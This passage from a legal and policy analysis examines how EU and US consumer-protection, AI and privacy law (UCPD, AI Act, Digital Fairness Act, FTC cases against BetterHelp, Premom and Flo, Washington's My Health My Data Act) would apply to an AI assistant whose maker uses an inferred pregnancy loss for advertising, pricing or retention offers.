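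Article 8 also refers to the "average consumer", who isn't bereaved. Under Article 5(3), a court can instead consider the average member of a vulnerable group, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on that group. The article lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, but not grief. The Commission's guidance treats these as examples, so a court following it could also treat bereaved people as vulnerable.

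### What a regulator must prove, and what a customer must prove

To stop the practice, a regulator has to show that it was likely to change people's decisions, but not that anyone lost money or that the maker acted intentionally or negligently. The paired chats suggested for investigating an assistant like Easylife would help. If the assistant recommends the paid app in 40% of the chats with a loss and 5% of those without, and the free alternatives disappear, the regulator has good evidence of a pattern. It would still need evidence that bereaved users bought something they would otherwise have refused.

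The woman is in a weaker position. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. But to claim €15, she would have to argue that her judgement was impaired when she subscribed and that she wouldn't have subscribed otherwise. Few people would want to argue this about a miscarriage. She also can't compare her conversation with another user's.

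A regulator would have a much easier case if the payment were hidden. The directive separately bans traders from including undisclosed paid adverts in search results and from concealing the commercial purpose of a message. If the assistant recommended the app without saying that its developer had paid, the regulator might not need to mention grief. But a company could comply with these rules by labelling the recommendation, and still show it when the person is least able to think about it.

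The same elements apply to use 5. The directive doesn't ban charging people different prices in itself, so a regulator would have to show that the hotel's higher price came with undue influence. A plea not to cancel a subscription fits the rule better, because Article 9 also lists timing and persistence as factors. If an assistant waited for a bad evening to make the plea, a regulator could consider both the timing and the use of the person's misfortune.

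### The AI Act's narrower bans

Two of the AI Act's prohibitions, which took effect in February 2025, seem to fit a conversation in which an AI assistant infers a pregnancy loss. Companies that breach them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities with the aim or effect of distorting her behaviour. Unlike the misfortune rule in the UCPD, it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Long-term depression could count as a disability, but a recent miscarriage usually would not, so a regulator would have to treat it as a social situation. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions make that difficult. They cover temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt, but exclude loneliness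 because anyone can experience it, which is also true of grief.

The guidelines suggest that exploiting such feelings might instead fall under Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Both provisions apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Selling someone a monthly subscription or an overpriced weekend is unlikely to meet that test. Selling to the same distressed person for months until she was in debt could meet it, since harm can build up over time, according to the Act's recitals.

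Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer emotions, but only in workplaces and education, so it does not cover an assistant that notices sadness in a woman at home asking about bleeding. The ban is also limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's body or behaviour. The prohibition itself does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission's guidelines apply that requirement to the ban. According to the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotions from facial expressions or the way someone types, but not software that infers them from the content of a text.

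Oddly, the ban would apply if her employer's assistant detected grief in the tremor of her voice, but not if it read "I can't face the office, we lost the baby". Even the voice system would be allowed if it had a medical or safety purpose. Lawmakers had reasons to worry about cameras and voice analysis, which they describe in the recitals as unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Text is often more reliable because people say what they feel and why. That makes it more useful to someone who wants to sell to a grieving person, so excluding text from the ban makes less sense for commercial uses.

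### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close some of these gaps. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the Act would turn the UCPD's rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. This would allow the Commission to investigate the most widespread breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, so not before the end of 2027 even if negotiations were unusually quick.

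Article 12 of the proposal would extend the ban on adverts based on profiling with special category data beyond online platforms. The maker of an assistant could no longer avoid the ban because the assistant is classed as a search engine, and Thursday's advert would be illegal on ChatGPT as well as on Instagram. The question about contextual adverts would remain, because Article 12 also covers only adverts based on profiling.

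The proposal would also add misfortune to the grounds of vulnerability in Article 5(3), using the words that now appear in Article 9(c). A court could then assess a recommendation from the perspective of a bereaved woman without interpreting "infirmity" broadly. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The misfortune would still have to be grave enough to impair her judgement. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that exhaustion, loneliness and emotional distress can all change how someone responds to commercial pressure. Many such states would not meet the threshold.

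Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm a minor or a vulnerable person. Meineck lists a particular misfortune among the grounds of vulnerability, so the rule would cover the woman's hotel price. But the trader must know "with reasonable certainty" that she is vulnerable. On Thursday the hotel might receive only a prediction from the assistant's maker that this customer is unlikely to compare prices. The hotel could then truthfully say that it knew nothing about a pregnancy, and the maker could say that it hadn't set the price.

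Traders would have no duty to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This is sensible, since a duty to investigate every customer's misfortunes would be worse than the problem. But a company could then stay uncertain about who is vulnerable by never recording what its model inferred.

The proposal is more helpful on attempts to keep a customer. Sibony and colleagues point out that it would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, the kind that unfair practices law protects. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the proposal's list of banned design tricks includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An assistant that pleaded with the woman every time she tried to cancel would break that rule whether or not she was grieving. Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch for features that encourage excessive use, including some AI interactions.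 Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, as cookie banners did.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain it. That ban could have covered adverts aimed at a user because she was sad, which neither Article 9 nor the DSA reliably covers.

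### Solove's case against lists of sensitive data

Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that inference can make almost any data sensitive. He wants lawmakers to drop lists of sensitive data and regulate according to use, harm and risk. He would see the treatment of sadness as a result of the deeper mistake of relying on such lists.

He also argues that the lists are arbitrary. Article 9 includes trade union membership but not debt or a home address, although a stalker who knows someone's address can do more damage than an advertiser who knows they belong to a union. In his view, harm depends mainly on how data is used rather than what kind of data it is, so lists restrict harmless uses of sensitive data too much and harmful uses of ordinary data too little.

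The woman's conversation supports much of this argument. Article 9 covers both a filter that hides baby adverts from her, which helps her, and the sale of her details to clinics, which exploits her. It may not cover a subscription offer timed to her low mood, which could harm her more than the clinic's advert. A law based on harm would distinguish these cases more sensibly.

Solove accepts that harm and risk are difficult to assess, but thinks lawmakers can't avoid the difficulty. The best reply is that someone has to assess them in every case, and the company has most of the evidence. The UCPD's misfortune rule is already close to what he recommends, since it covers conduct and its effects whatever the type of data. To apply it to one recommendation, a regulator has to establish what the company knew, how much pressure it applied and what the customer would otherwise have done. Under Article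 26(3), a regulator has to show that a platform used health data in a profile and used that profile to choose an advert, but doesn't have to assess how the advert affected the woman who saw it.

Harm from advertising is particularly hard to prove because each person usually suffers little of it and may not know the cause. Even in the Easylife case, the ICO couldn't put a figure on the financial damage. Domínguez de Olazábal makes a similar point about manipulative design. Much of it was arguably illegal already, but it still spread while regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, so she welcomes a list of banned practices.

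The LinkedIn case is some evidence that a ban on using listed categories of data can work faster. Civil society groups complained that advertisers could use membership of LinkedIn groups to target people by special category data, and the Commission asked the company for information. LinkedIn withdrew the option in the EU in June 2024, without anyone having to show that a user had been harmed. But the complaint about X shows that even a clear rule needs an authority willing to enforce it.

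The category is also less clear for conversations than for group memberships, and companies and regulators will disagree about how strong a clue to someone's health must be. This uncertainty does less damage in Article 26(3) than in Article 9, because the DSA rule applies the list only to a particular use. A platform that misjudges a doubtful case loses one way of choosing an advert, and the assistant can still answer her question about bleeding. A list of sensitive data tied to specific uses answers much of Solove's objection and is easier to enforce than a test of harm. Lawmakers would still need something like the misfortune rule for distress, because no list is likely to define sadness precisely.

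### Which of the five uses the European bans cover

Article 26(3) covers Thursday's advert (use 2) on an online platform, and Monday's (use 1) if it was chosen by profiling. It apparently won't cover either on ChatGPT until something like the Digital Fairness Act becomes law. The UCPD covers recommendations, prices and retention prompts (uses 3 and 5) only when they involve real pressure, and the AI Act adds little unless the harm is serious. None of these laws directly prohibits the maker from passing the signal to a partner (use 4), though a platform that received it couldn't use it to target adverts. From January 2027 researchers will be able to examine ChatGPT's advert repository and request internal data, which may reveal adverts linked to health. The repository may not include sales pitches the assistant makes in its own replies, so investigators would still need paired chats to find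 them.

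## BetterHelp, Premom and Flo: American cases on intimate health data passed to advertisers

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. When a company uses health information for adverts, American regulators mostly ask what it had told its users and who received the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, asked this about BetterHelp, an online counselling service, and two fertility apps, Premom and Flo. Flo's users also sued, and in August 2025 a jury found against Meta.

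### Why HIPAA rarely covers an app or an assistant

Whether the best-known US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies depends on who holds the information, not how sensitive it is. The law covers health insurers, the clearing houses that process their claims, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors who handle patient data for them. If the woman in the example asks a hospital nurse how long bleeding lasts, HIPAA protects the record of her question, but it doesn't if she asks an ordinary consumer assistant, because the assistant's maker isn't treating her or working for anyone who is.

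A therapy service can fall partly outside HIPAA. The complaint in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with BetterHelp alleges that the law didn't apply to hundreds of the company's therapists, and that BetterHelp didn't know which ones. BetterHelp displayed a "HIPAA" seal on its websites from 2013 to 2020, although no agency or outside body had checked whether its practices complied with the law.

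The FTC doesn't enforce HIPAA. In letters to people who had commented on the BetterHelp case, the FTC (2023) described its primary tool as Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair, even if it misleads no one, when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

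The agency also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule. Companies that keep personal health records must tell users, the FTC and sometimes the media when somebody acquires identifiable health information without the user's authorisation. Davis Polk's *FTC brings enforcement action under Health Breach Notification Rule against fertility app* explains that the FTC has applied the rule to companies that shared the data intentionally, so a "breach" need not involve hackers. The rule also lets the FTC seek fines, which it generally can't do for a first violation of Section 5.

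### BetterHelp and the fact of seeking therapy

BetterHelp charged $60 to $90 a week for counselling. New customers first filled in a questionnaire, where BetterHelp asked many of them whether they were "experiencing overwhelming sadness, grief, or depression" and whether they had thought they would be better off dead. From at least August 2017 until December 2020, BetterHelp promised customers, in a message beside a question about medication, that their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". On its services for Christians, LGBTQ people and teenagers, it also promised never to share email addresses with anyone.

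According to the FTC, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook in 2017 and 2018. Facebook matched over 4 million of them to its users' accounts, so BetterHelp could advertise to those people again or ask Facebook to find others like them. BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, turning each into a string of letters and numbers. This would have hidden them from a thief, but BetterHelp knew Facebook could still identify its own users.

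The FTC treated BetterHelp users' email addresses as health information, though an address alone reveals nothing about health, because BetterHelp collected them only from people who were taking steps to get therapy. Datatilsynet reasoned similarly that using Grindr reveals something about a person's sexual orientation. A list of everyone who uses a general assistant wouldn't reveal much, since people also use assistants for recipes and tax forms. If the maker shared a list of selected users, the sensitive information would be the criterion it used to select them.

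BetterHelp also passed on answers to its questionnaire. Between November 2018 and March 2020, it used tracking code on its sites to tell Facebook that over 1.5 million people had been in therapy before. BetterHelp labelled this answer "AddToWishlist", which an outsider would not have understood, but one of its marketing analysts had told a Facebook employee what it meant. BetterHelp had let this analyst, a recent graduate with no marketing experience, decide which health information to upload. An AI assistant's topic label, such as "rest and recovery", could reveal a pregnancy loss in the same way if an advertiser learned which chats produced it.

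Snapchat received the email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors, and Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo also received email addresses. In the notice it had to send its users, BetterHelp said it didn't share their messages or session transcripts with these companies. So the fact that people wanted a therapist, along with a few of their answers from the form, was enough for the advertising to bring in hundreds of thousands of customers.

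BetterHelp users complained when news reports revealed the data sharing in February 2020. One objected to adverts "targeting my mental health 'weakness'". Staff replied with a scripted denial. Easylife's customers, who never learned they had been profiled, had made no such complaints.

The FTC finalized the settlement in July 2023. BetterHelp, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, paid $7.8 million, about 1% of its 2021 revenue, for partial refunds. The order bans it from disclosing health information to third parties for advertising, and from disclosing a person's other information to target ads at them. BetterHelp must get explicit consent to share personal information with third parties for other purposes.

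The FTC alleged that customers had paid more for the counselling because they believed the privacy promises, so they had lost money whether or not the adverts upset them. This argument about harm was not available to the ICO in the Easylife case, and would be difficult to use for someone with a free assistant.

### Premom and tracking code inside an app

Premom helps people trying to conceive. According to the FTC's business blog, it collected the dates of users' periods, their hormone test results and when their pregnancies started and ended. In its July 2020 privacy policy, Premom promised, in capital letters, never to share "any data related to your health" with third parties without users' consent or knowledge.

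The Premom app contained software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code from other companies. An SDK can save a developer from building its own tools for measuring how people use an app, but it may also send a record of each user's actions to the company that wrote it. CyberScoop reports that, as far back as 2018, Google and the marketing firm AppsFlyer received Premom "events" with labels that conveyed sensitive health information. Premom also sent two Chinese analytics companies users' precise locations and device identifiers that users couldn't reset without buying a new phone.

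Easy Healthcare, the company behind Premom, agreed in 2023 to pay a $100,000 penalty for breaking the breach notification rule. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Mobile Health Application Developer Ordered to Modify Business Practices* explains that this amount reflected the company's ability to pay. The company paid another $100,000 in total to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia. Several users who commented under the FTC's blog post were angry that the government would keep the penalty, which one called "a little pocket change".

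In its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois permanently banned Easy Healthcare from disclosing health information to third parties for advertising. The company needs explicit consent to share it for other purposes. The order allows contextual adverts if the company doesn't disclose the user's information, build a profile from it or use it to change what she sees outside the current interaction. If an assistant's maker were under the same order, it could show the clinic's advert on Monday (use 1) as long as the clinic learned nothing about the woman. Thursday's advert (use 2) wouldn't qualify for that exception, because it would depend on information saved from Monday.

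The breach notification rule fitted Premom fairly well, but it may not fit a general assistant. The order defines a personal health record as an electronic record that can draw on multiple sources and is managed mainly for the individual. Premom could import data from Apple Health. An assistant connected to a user's medical records or fitness tracker looks similar. One that only remembers chats about bleeding, prams and hotels is less like what most people would call a health record, and its maker could reasonably argue that the rule doesn't apply.

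### Flo's settlement without a fine

Flo is an app for tracking periods, ovulation and pregnancy. It told users that it wouldn't disclose information about their cycles, pregnancies or symptoms to third parties. According to the FTC's *Flo Health, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), Flo sent app events containing such information, including one called "R_Pregnancy_Week_Chosen", to outside marketing and analytics firms, including Facebook's and Google's analytics divisions. Flo had accepted terms that let several recipients use the data for their own purposes, and Facebook used it for its own research and product development from June 2016 to February 2019. Flo stopped the practice the day after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

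Commissioner Noah Phillips wrote that the events conveyed health information because of their names, and that "Event 1" would have been generic. That is true of a single event the recipient can't interpret, but BetterHelp's "AddToWishlist" was also generic until someone explained it, and the What to Expect app disclosed a pregnancy loss by leaving a field blank. A system that compares many users' events with their later purchases may be able to infer what an event means without a descriptive name.

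The FTC's settlement with Flo, finalized in 2021, required no payment. Flo had to notify its users, tell the recipients of their health data to destroy it, and obtain an outside review of its privacy practices. Two commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, thought the breach notification rule also covered Flo. Commissioner Noah Phillips disagreed because the FTC had never applied the rule to an app of that kind. In 2023, the FTC applied it to Premom, a similar app.

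The BetterHelp and Premom orders prohibit sharing health data for advertising, but Flo's does not. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Flo allows any disclosure to a third party if the user has expressly agreed, after a separate notice naming the recipients, the types of data and the purposes. A woman using Flo could therefore agree to let an advertiser know about a pregnancy loss, whereas BetterHelp's order bans sharing health data for advertising even with the user's consent.

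The later orders are also clearer about inferences. Flo's definition of health information covers any identifiable information "relating to health", with pregnancy and childbirth among the examples, but leaves unclear whether inferences count. BetterHelp's and Premom's definitions expressly include inferred data. The change matters for the woman in the example because she never wrote "miscarriage". But each order binds only the company that signed it, and for others it is only a guide to what the FTC is likely to demand.

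### The verdict against Meta

Individuals can't sue under Section 5, so Flo's users relied on other laws, including the California Invasion of Privacy Act. This wiretapping law prohibits eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication unless everyone involved consents. The users argued that their answers to Flo's questions about periods and pregnancy were communications with Flo, and that Meta had eavesdropped on them through its SDK.

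In early August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco agreed. MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* quotes the jury's finding that Meta "intentionally eavesdropped on and/or recorded their conversations". Meta called the claims false and said that its terms prohibit developers from sending it health information. Those terms didn't stop the data from arriving, and the jury held Meta liable despite them.

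The other defendants had settled, Flo in the middle of the trial. *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the users' law firms, puts the settlements at $59.5 million. The FTC had obtained no money from Flo for much the same conduct.

The damages against Meta could be far larger. In September 2025 the users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). The class consists of Flo's users in California, and every 100,000 members would add $500 million at that rate. Acuris' *CIPA Jury Verdict Against Meta Series* more cautiously suggested that the damages, due to be decided in 2026, could run into the hundreds of millions. Meta planned to ask the judge to overturn the verdict. Udegbe's *Frasco v. Flo Health*, a post on a privacy vendor's blog, reports that the judge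 refused. The headline on Labaton Keller Sucharow's page, as updated on 30 June 2026, still gave a total for the settlements but no sum for the verdict.

The verdict doesn't bind other courts, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* points out, and other juries may see tracking code differently. It is still a serious warning to advertising companies, because the jury found Meta liable as the recipient of the data even though Flo had made the promises.

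An assistant's maker is in a different position from Meta in the Flo case. Flo's users thought they were dealing only with Flo, but the woman knows that the assistant receives what she types, and she can see the conversation saved in her history. She would struggle to argue that the maker had eavesdropped on a conversation with its own product. The argument would be stronger against an outside advertising company whose tracking code copied her messages from the assistant's website.

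### When the advertising company owns the assistant

In all three FTC cases, the data went to another company. Meta both makes an assistant and sells adverts on its own social networks. It could in principle infer a user's pregnancy loss from a chat and choose an advert for her Instagram feed without sending the information outside the company.

The bans in the BetterHelp and Premom orders apply to disclosure to a "third party", so they wouldn't stop an AI assistant's maker from using health data in its own advertising system. Neither order counts the company itself as a third party, or a contractor that uses the data only on the company's instructions, so the maker could also hire a specialist to run the system.

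Still, the complaint against BetterHelp went further than the ban, because three of its eight counts also covered BetterHelp's own use of health information. One alleged that BetterHelp unfairly failed to get explicit consent before collecting, using and disclosing the information. The other two alleged that it deceived people about using the information for advertising. For example, BetterHelp had used information about roughly 600,000 people on its LGBTQ service to better target its Facebook adverts.

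That gives the FTC a basis for a case against a company that keeps its assistant's data in-house, but not a strong precedent. BetterHelp used the information mainly by working with Facebook, so its use was hard to separate from its disclosures. The likely injuries the FTC described were mostly results of disclosure, such as embarrassment or losing a job. BetterHelp also settled, so no court decided whether internal use alone would have been unfair.

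Showing an advert might also disclose something. Suppose a clinic asks the maker to show its advert only to women who seem to have lost a pregnancy. The maker gives the clinic no names, but when a woman clicks, the clinic learns that this visitor to its website belongs to that group. If she books an appointment, it also learns her name. A regulator could reasonably treat this as disclosure, much as the FTC treated BetterHelp's list of email addresses. The argument wouldn't apply to a spa hotel that had asked only for "people likely to book".

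### When the maker promised nothing

A company can't easily avoid making promises, because its privacy policy has to describe how it uses data. Until November 2018, BetterHelp's policies listed several uses of health information and didn't mention advertising. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive, since readers would take the list to be complete. An assistant's maker could therefore face a similar allegation if its policy said it used chats "to provide and improve the service" but it also used them to sell a retreat.

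The case is harder if an assistant's maker openly states, "We use your conversations, including what they suggest about your health, to personalise adverts." If this notice is accurate and easy to find, the company hasn't deceived anyone. A notice buried in a long document might not be enough. The FTC criticised BetterHelp for putting its privacy assurances in large text but linking to its policy in small, faint text at the bottom of the page.

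The FTC would then have to rely on unfairness. It would need to show that the adverts cause substantial injury, and an unwelcome hotel advert may seem minor to a judge. It would also need to show that the woman couldn't reasonably have avoided them. In the BetterHelp case, the FTC argued that users couldn't have protected themselves because the company had concealed what it was doing. The FTC couldn't make that argument against a company that discloses its practice, although it could reply that nobody chooses an assistant while thinking about a future miscarriage. The maker would also argue that adverts pay for a free service that benefits millions of people.

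The main weakness of the American approach compared with Article 9 is that Section 5 may require little more than an honest privacy policy, while Article 9 requires explicit consent however honest the policy is. Some states require more, including Washington, which has its own health data law.

### Why a published promise matters

OpenAI has publicly promised not to show adverts near sensitive topics. No federal law required this promise, but the FTC can enforce it.

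If adverts for private clinics regularly appeared beside questions about bleeding, the FTC would need to show that OpenAI had made the promise, that it was untrue and that it mattered to users. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone was distressed or that the company intended to mislead. It should be easy to show that a promise about health mattered to users. A senior BetterHelp employee told investigators that people want to keep the fact that they are in therapy private, and the same is surely true of a miscarriage.

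One misplaced advert would be weaker evidence, especially if the company had said only that it tries to keep adverts away from health chats. OpenAI's promise also applies only to where adverts appear, so its wording doesn't cover Thursday's hotel advert. The FTC considers the overall impression on a reasonable user, who might well take the promise to mean that her health wouldn't influence adverts at all. But a court could read the promise literally.

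Liability for broken privacy promises could lead companies to promise less or use vaguer wording. BetterHelp first said that "any information" in its questionnaire would stay private, then changed this to "this information" and later to "your health information", before removing the statement in October 2021. But the FTC alleged that the original assurances helped BetterHelp attract customers and charge them more, so a company that withdraws such assurances gives up that advantage.

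A company also can't safely apply a weaker promise to chats it already has. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for renting out customers' data after promising not to and then changing its policy to cover information it had already collected. If an assistant's maker dropped its promise, it could still be liable for later using chats it collected while the promise was in force.

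A company's promise can also protect facts that the law doesn't class as health data. If a company says it won't use conversations to choose adverts, that covers a message about feeling low as well as one about a miscarriage, and nobody has to decide whether sadness is a medical condition. An American user with a broad promise could therefore have better protection for a passing low mood than a European who relies on Article 9.

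### The FTC's interest in chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It was mainly concerned with children and teenagers, but it also asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations, facts it would need for a case about uses 2 to 5. The orders were issued for a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The following month, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the FTC to act against Meta's plan to personalise adverts using conversations with Meta AI.

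### Which of the five uses the American cases cover

The FTC cases mostly concern use 4, where a company passes health information to others, and the BetterHelp and Premom orders expressly cover inferences. A maker that chooses adverts within its own systems (uses 1 and 2) clearly risks FTC action only if it has promised not to show such adverts or has hidden the practice. Recommendations and well-timed offers (uses 3 and 5) are less likely to break a promise, because companies tend to mention adverts in their promises about health. Researchers can record what an SDK sends from a phone, and journalists exposed both Flo and BetterHelp. If the data stays within one company, the FTC would probably have to demand internal records or hear from an employee to discover how it is used.

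## Washington's and Utah's laws on health inferences and chatbots

The FTC, which works case by case, may find it hard to stop a company that openly admits using health conversations for adverts. Two states have passed laws that apply regardless of what the company promised. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health data held by most businesses, including facts they have only inferred. Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, covers only mental health chatbots, but it directly restricts choosing adverts based on what people type.

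### What Washington counts as health data

Washington's legislature passed the Act less than a year after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington (ACLU-WA, 2023) campaigned for it, arguing that no one's health information should be collected and shared without their permission or knowledge. The Act covers health data that HIPAA does not, such as the records of a period-tracking app. Its main rules have applied to larger companies since 31 March 2024 and to small businesses since 30 June 2024.

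The Act defines consumer health data as personal information that can reasonably be linked to a consumer and identifies her past, present or future physical or mental health status. Its examples include symptoms, bodily functions and reproductive health information. They also include information that a company derives from non-health information and uses to connect someone with a health status, including "inferred, or emergent data by any means, including algorithms or machine learning".

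The woman's question about bleeding is therefore health data as soon as she types it, because it describes a symptom. Her question about the pram isn't, but it becomes health data if the assistant's maker uses it to infer that she has lost a pregnancy. So does a topic label such as "rest and recovery", if the maker uses it as a proxy for the loss. Her message about feeling low describes her mental state, but its status is less certain because the Act doesn't define "mental health status" clearly enough to show whether it includes ordinary sadness.

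*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2025) gives examples of what the definition covers and excludes. A record that someone bought toilet paper isn't health data, but an app that tracks digestion does collect health data. A purchase of non-prescription medicine counts only if the company draws a conclusion about the buyer's health from it. This is closer to the ICO's test than to *Lindenapotheke*, under which the order itself is health data.

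A shop's advert system might learn, without labelling anyone, to show spa hotels to people who return prams. The shop could therefore say that it wasn't identifying anyone's health. An assistant's maker would find this harder to argue, because the question about bleeding is already health data and the Act regulates any use of it.

### Target's pregnancy score and the angry father

As an example of inferred health data, the Attorney General's Office cites a retailer that, according to 2012 media reports, gave shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score". The score counts as consumer health data even though the retailer calculated it from ordinary purchases.

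The retailer was Target. Charles Duhigg described the score in The New York Times Magazine in February 2012, relying partly on interviews with Andrew Pole, a Target statistician. Pole had studied the purchases of women whose due dates Target knew from its baby registry. He found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that together indicated whether a customer was pregnant and roughly when she would give birth. Target could then time its coupons to the stage of her pregnancy. Duhigg also reported that Target placed baby coupons next to offers for unrelated products, such as lawnmowers, so that women wouldn't realise the company had singled them out.

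The famous part of the story is much less certain. In Duhigg's account, a man walked into a Target near Minneapolis and complained that the company was sending his teenage daughter coupons for cribs. When the manager rang a few days later to apologise again, the father said his daughter was pregnant. Duhigg attributed the story to an employee who had taken part in the conversation. He didn't name the father or daughter, or show that the score had triggered the coupons. Target may have sent them to her by chance, since a store that sends out a lot of baby coupons will reach some pregnant teenagers.

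Later retellings turned this into proof that Target had worked out the pregnancy before the girl's father knew. They also often repeat that the model could give an 87% chance that a customer was pregnant, but Duhigg used that number for an invented shopper. He gave no error rate, so readers can't tell how many women who weren't pregnant received the same coupons. Target told him that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but didn't address them individually.

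The Attorney General's guidance would hold even if the father's story were untrue and the score were often wrong, because Target would still have been trying to identify pregnant customers. A correct score could also have become outdated. If a customer miscarried, her earlier purchases of lotion and supplements would still have pointed to a due date, and Target could have kept sending her crib coupons.

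### Separate permissions to collect, share and sell

The Act requires a different permission for each stage of handling health data. A company may collect the data only if the consumer consents for a specified purpose or the collection is necessary to provide a product or service she has requested. The Act defines "collect" unusually broadly, to include inferring, deriving and otherwise processing the data. The assistant's maker is therefore collecting health data when the assistant infers from Monday's chat that she has lost a pregnancy, even if the information never leaves the company.

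She asked how long bleeding lasts, so the assistant can use her health information to answer. Using that conversation to choose Thursday's hotel advert isn't necessary for anything she asked for. The exception concerns what the consumer requested, which weakens any argument from the maker that it couldn't provide a free assistant without adverts. The maker could also sell adverts that ignore her health.

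The company needs a second, separate consent to share the data, unless the sharing is necessary for a service she requested. This rule covers sharing with affiliates (companies under common ownership) as well as with outsiders. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as either consent.

The rules on selling are stricter still. The consumer must sign an authorisation that names the buyer and describes the data and the purpose. It expires after a year, and the company can't refuse to serve her if she won't sign. The buyer and seller must both keep a copy for six years. If she asks for her health data to be deleted during that time, they can meet both duties by keeping the form and blacking out its description of the data. Exchanging data for something valuable other than money also counts as a sale, so a maker who traded the signal for a partner's data would need her signature too. Few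 women would sign a form that lets a named clinic buy data revealing their miscarriage, so in practice the rules come close to banning such sales.

These rules handle the protective filter better than Article 9 of the GDPR does. If the woman writes "please stop showing me baby things", she has requested a service. The maker may then process only the data needed to provide that service, but it doesn't need the explicit consent that Article 9 would require.

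### Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, prohibits companies from selling sensitive data, including data they use to identify someone's health status, even with the person's consent. They also can't collect, process or share such data unless this is strictly necessary for a specific product or service the person requested.

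That second rule matters more for an assistant that sells its own adverts. In Washington, the maker could show the woman a well-designed consent box and, if she ticked it, use Monday's chat to personalise an advert on Thursday. In Maryland, it would have to show that the personalised advert was strictly necessary for something she had asked for, which seems close to impossible. The drawback of Maryland's rule is that she can't opt in to such adverts even if she wants them.

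Maryland's definition is narrower than Washington's because it covers only data that the company "uses to identify" a person's health status. The maker of a system that had learned the pattern without labelling anyone could argue that it wasn't identifying anyone's health status. Individuals also can't sue under the Act itself, so they depend on the state to bring that case.

Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) counts twenty states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws in effect and lists Maryland among those that tightened their requirements in 2026. Washington isn't one of the twenty. In August, its attorney general, Nick Brown, published a report asking lawmakers for stronger privacy protections (WilmerHale, *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report*, 2026).

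### A right to sue that few people have used

A breach of the My Health My Data Act is automatically a breach of Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general and private individuals can enforce. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes that similar laws in other states don't let individuals sue. Penalties can reach $7,500 per violation, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington's My Health My Data Privacy Law*.

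But an individual must also show that the breach injured her "business or property", and Washington's courts don't treat distress as that kind of injury. The woman in the example couldn't win by proving only that Thursday's advert upset her. She would have a better claim over the hotel's price (use 5), because she would have lost money, but she is unlikely to discover that anyone else paid less.

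A Washington resident brought the first lawsuit, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, on 10 February 2025. She claimed that Amazon's advertising code, embedded in other companies' apps, had collected location and biometric data that could show when people sought health care. Amazon denied this and told News From The States that its agreements prohibit publishers from sending it anything that could be consumer health data. Meta relied on similar terms in the Flo case and lost, though under a different law.

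Maxwell's claim has weaknesses that a case about Monday's chat wouldn't have. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that she didn't allege that Amazon had linked the locations to an individual or identified any as medical facilities, and neither step is needed for a message about bleeding. According to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025), her lawyers also had to explain what she had lost, and one of their theories was that Amazon had taken the value of her data.

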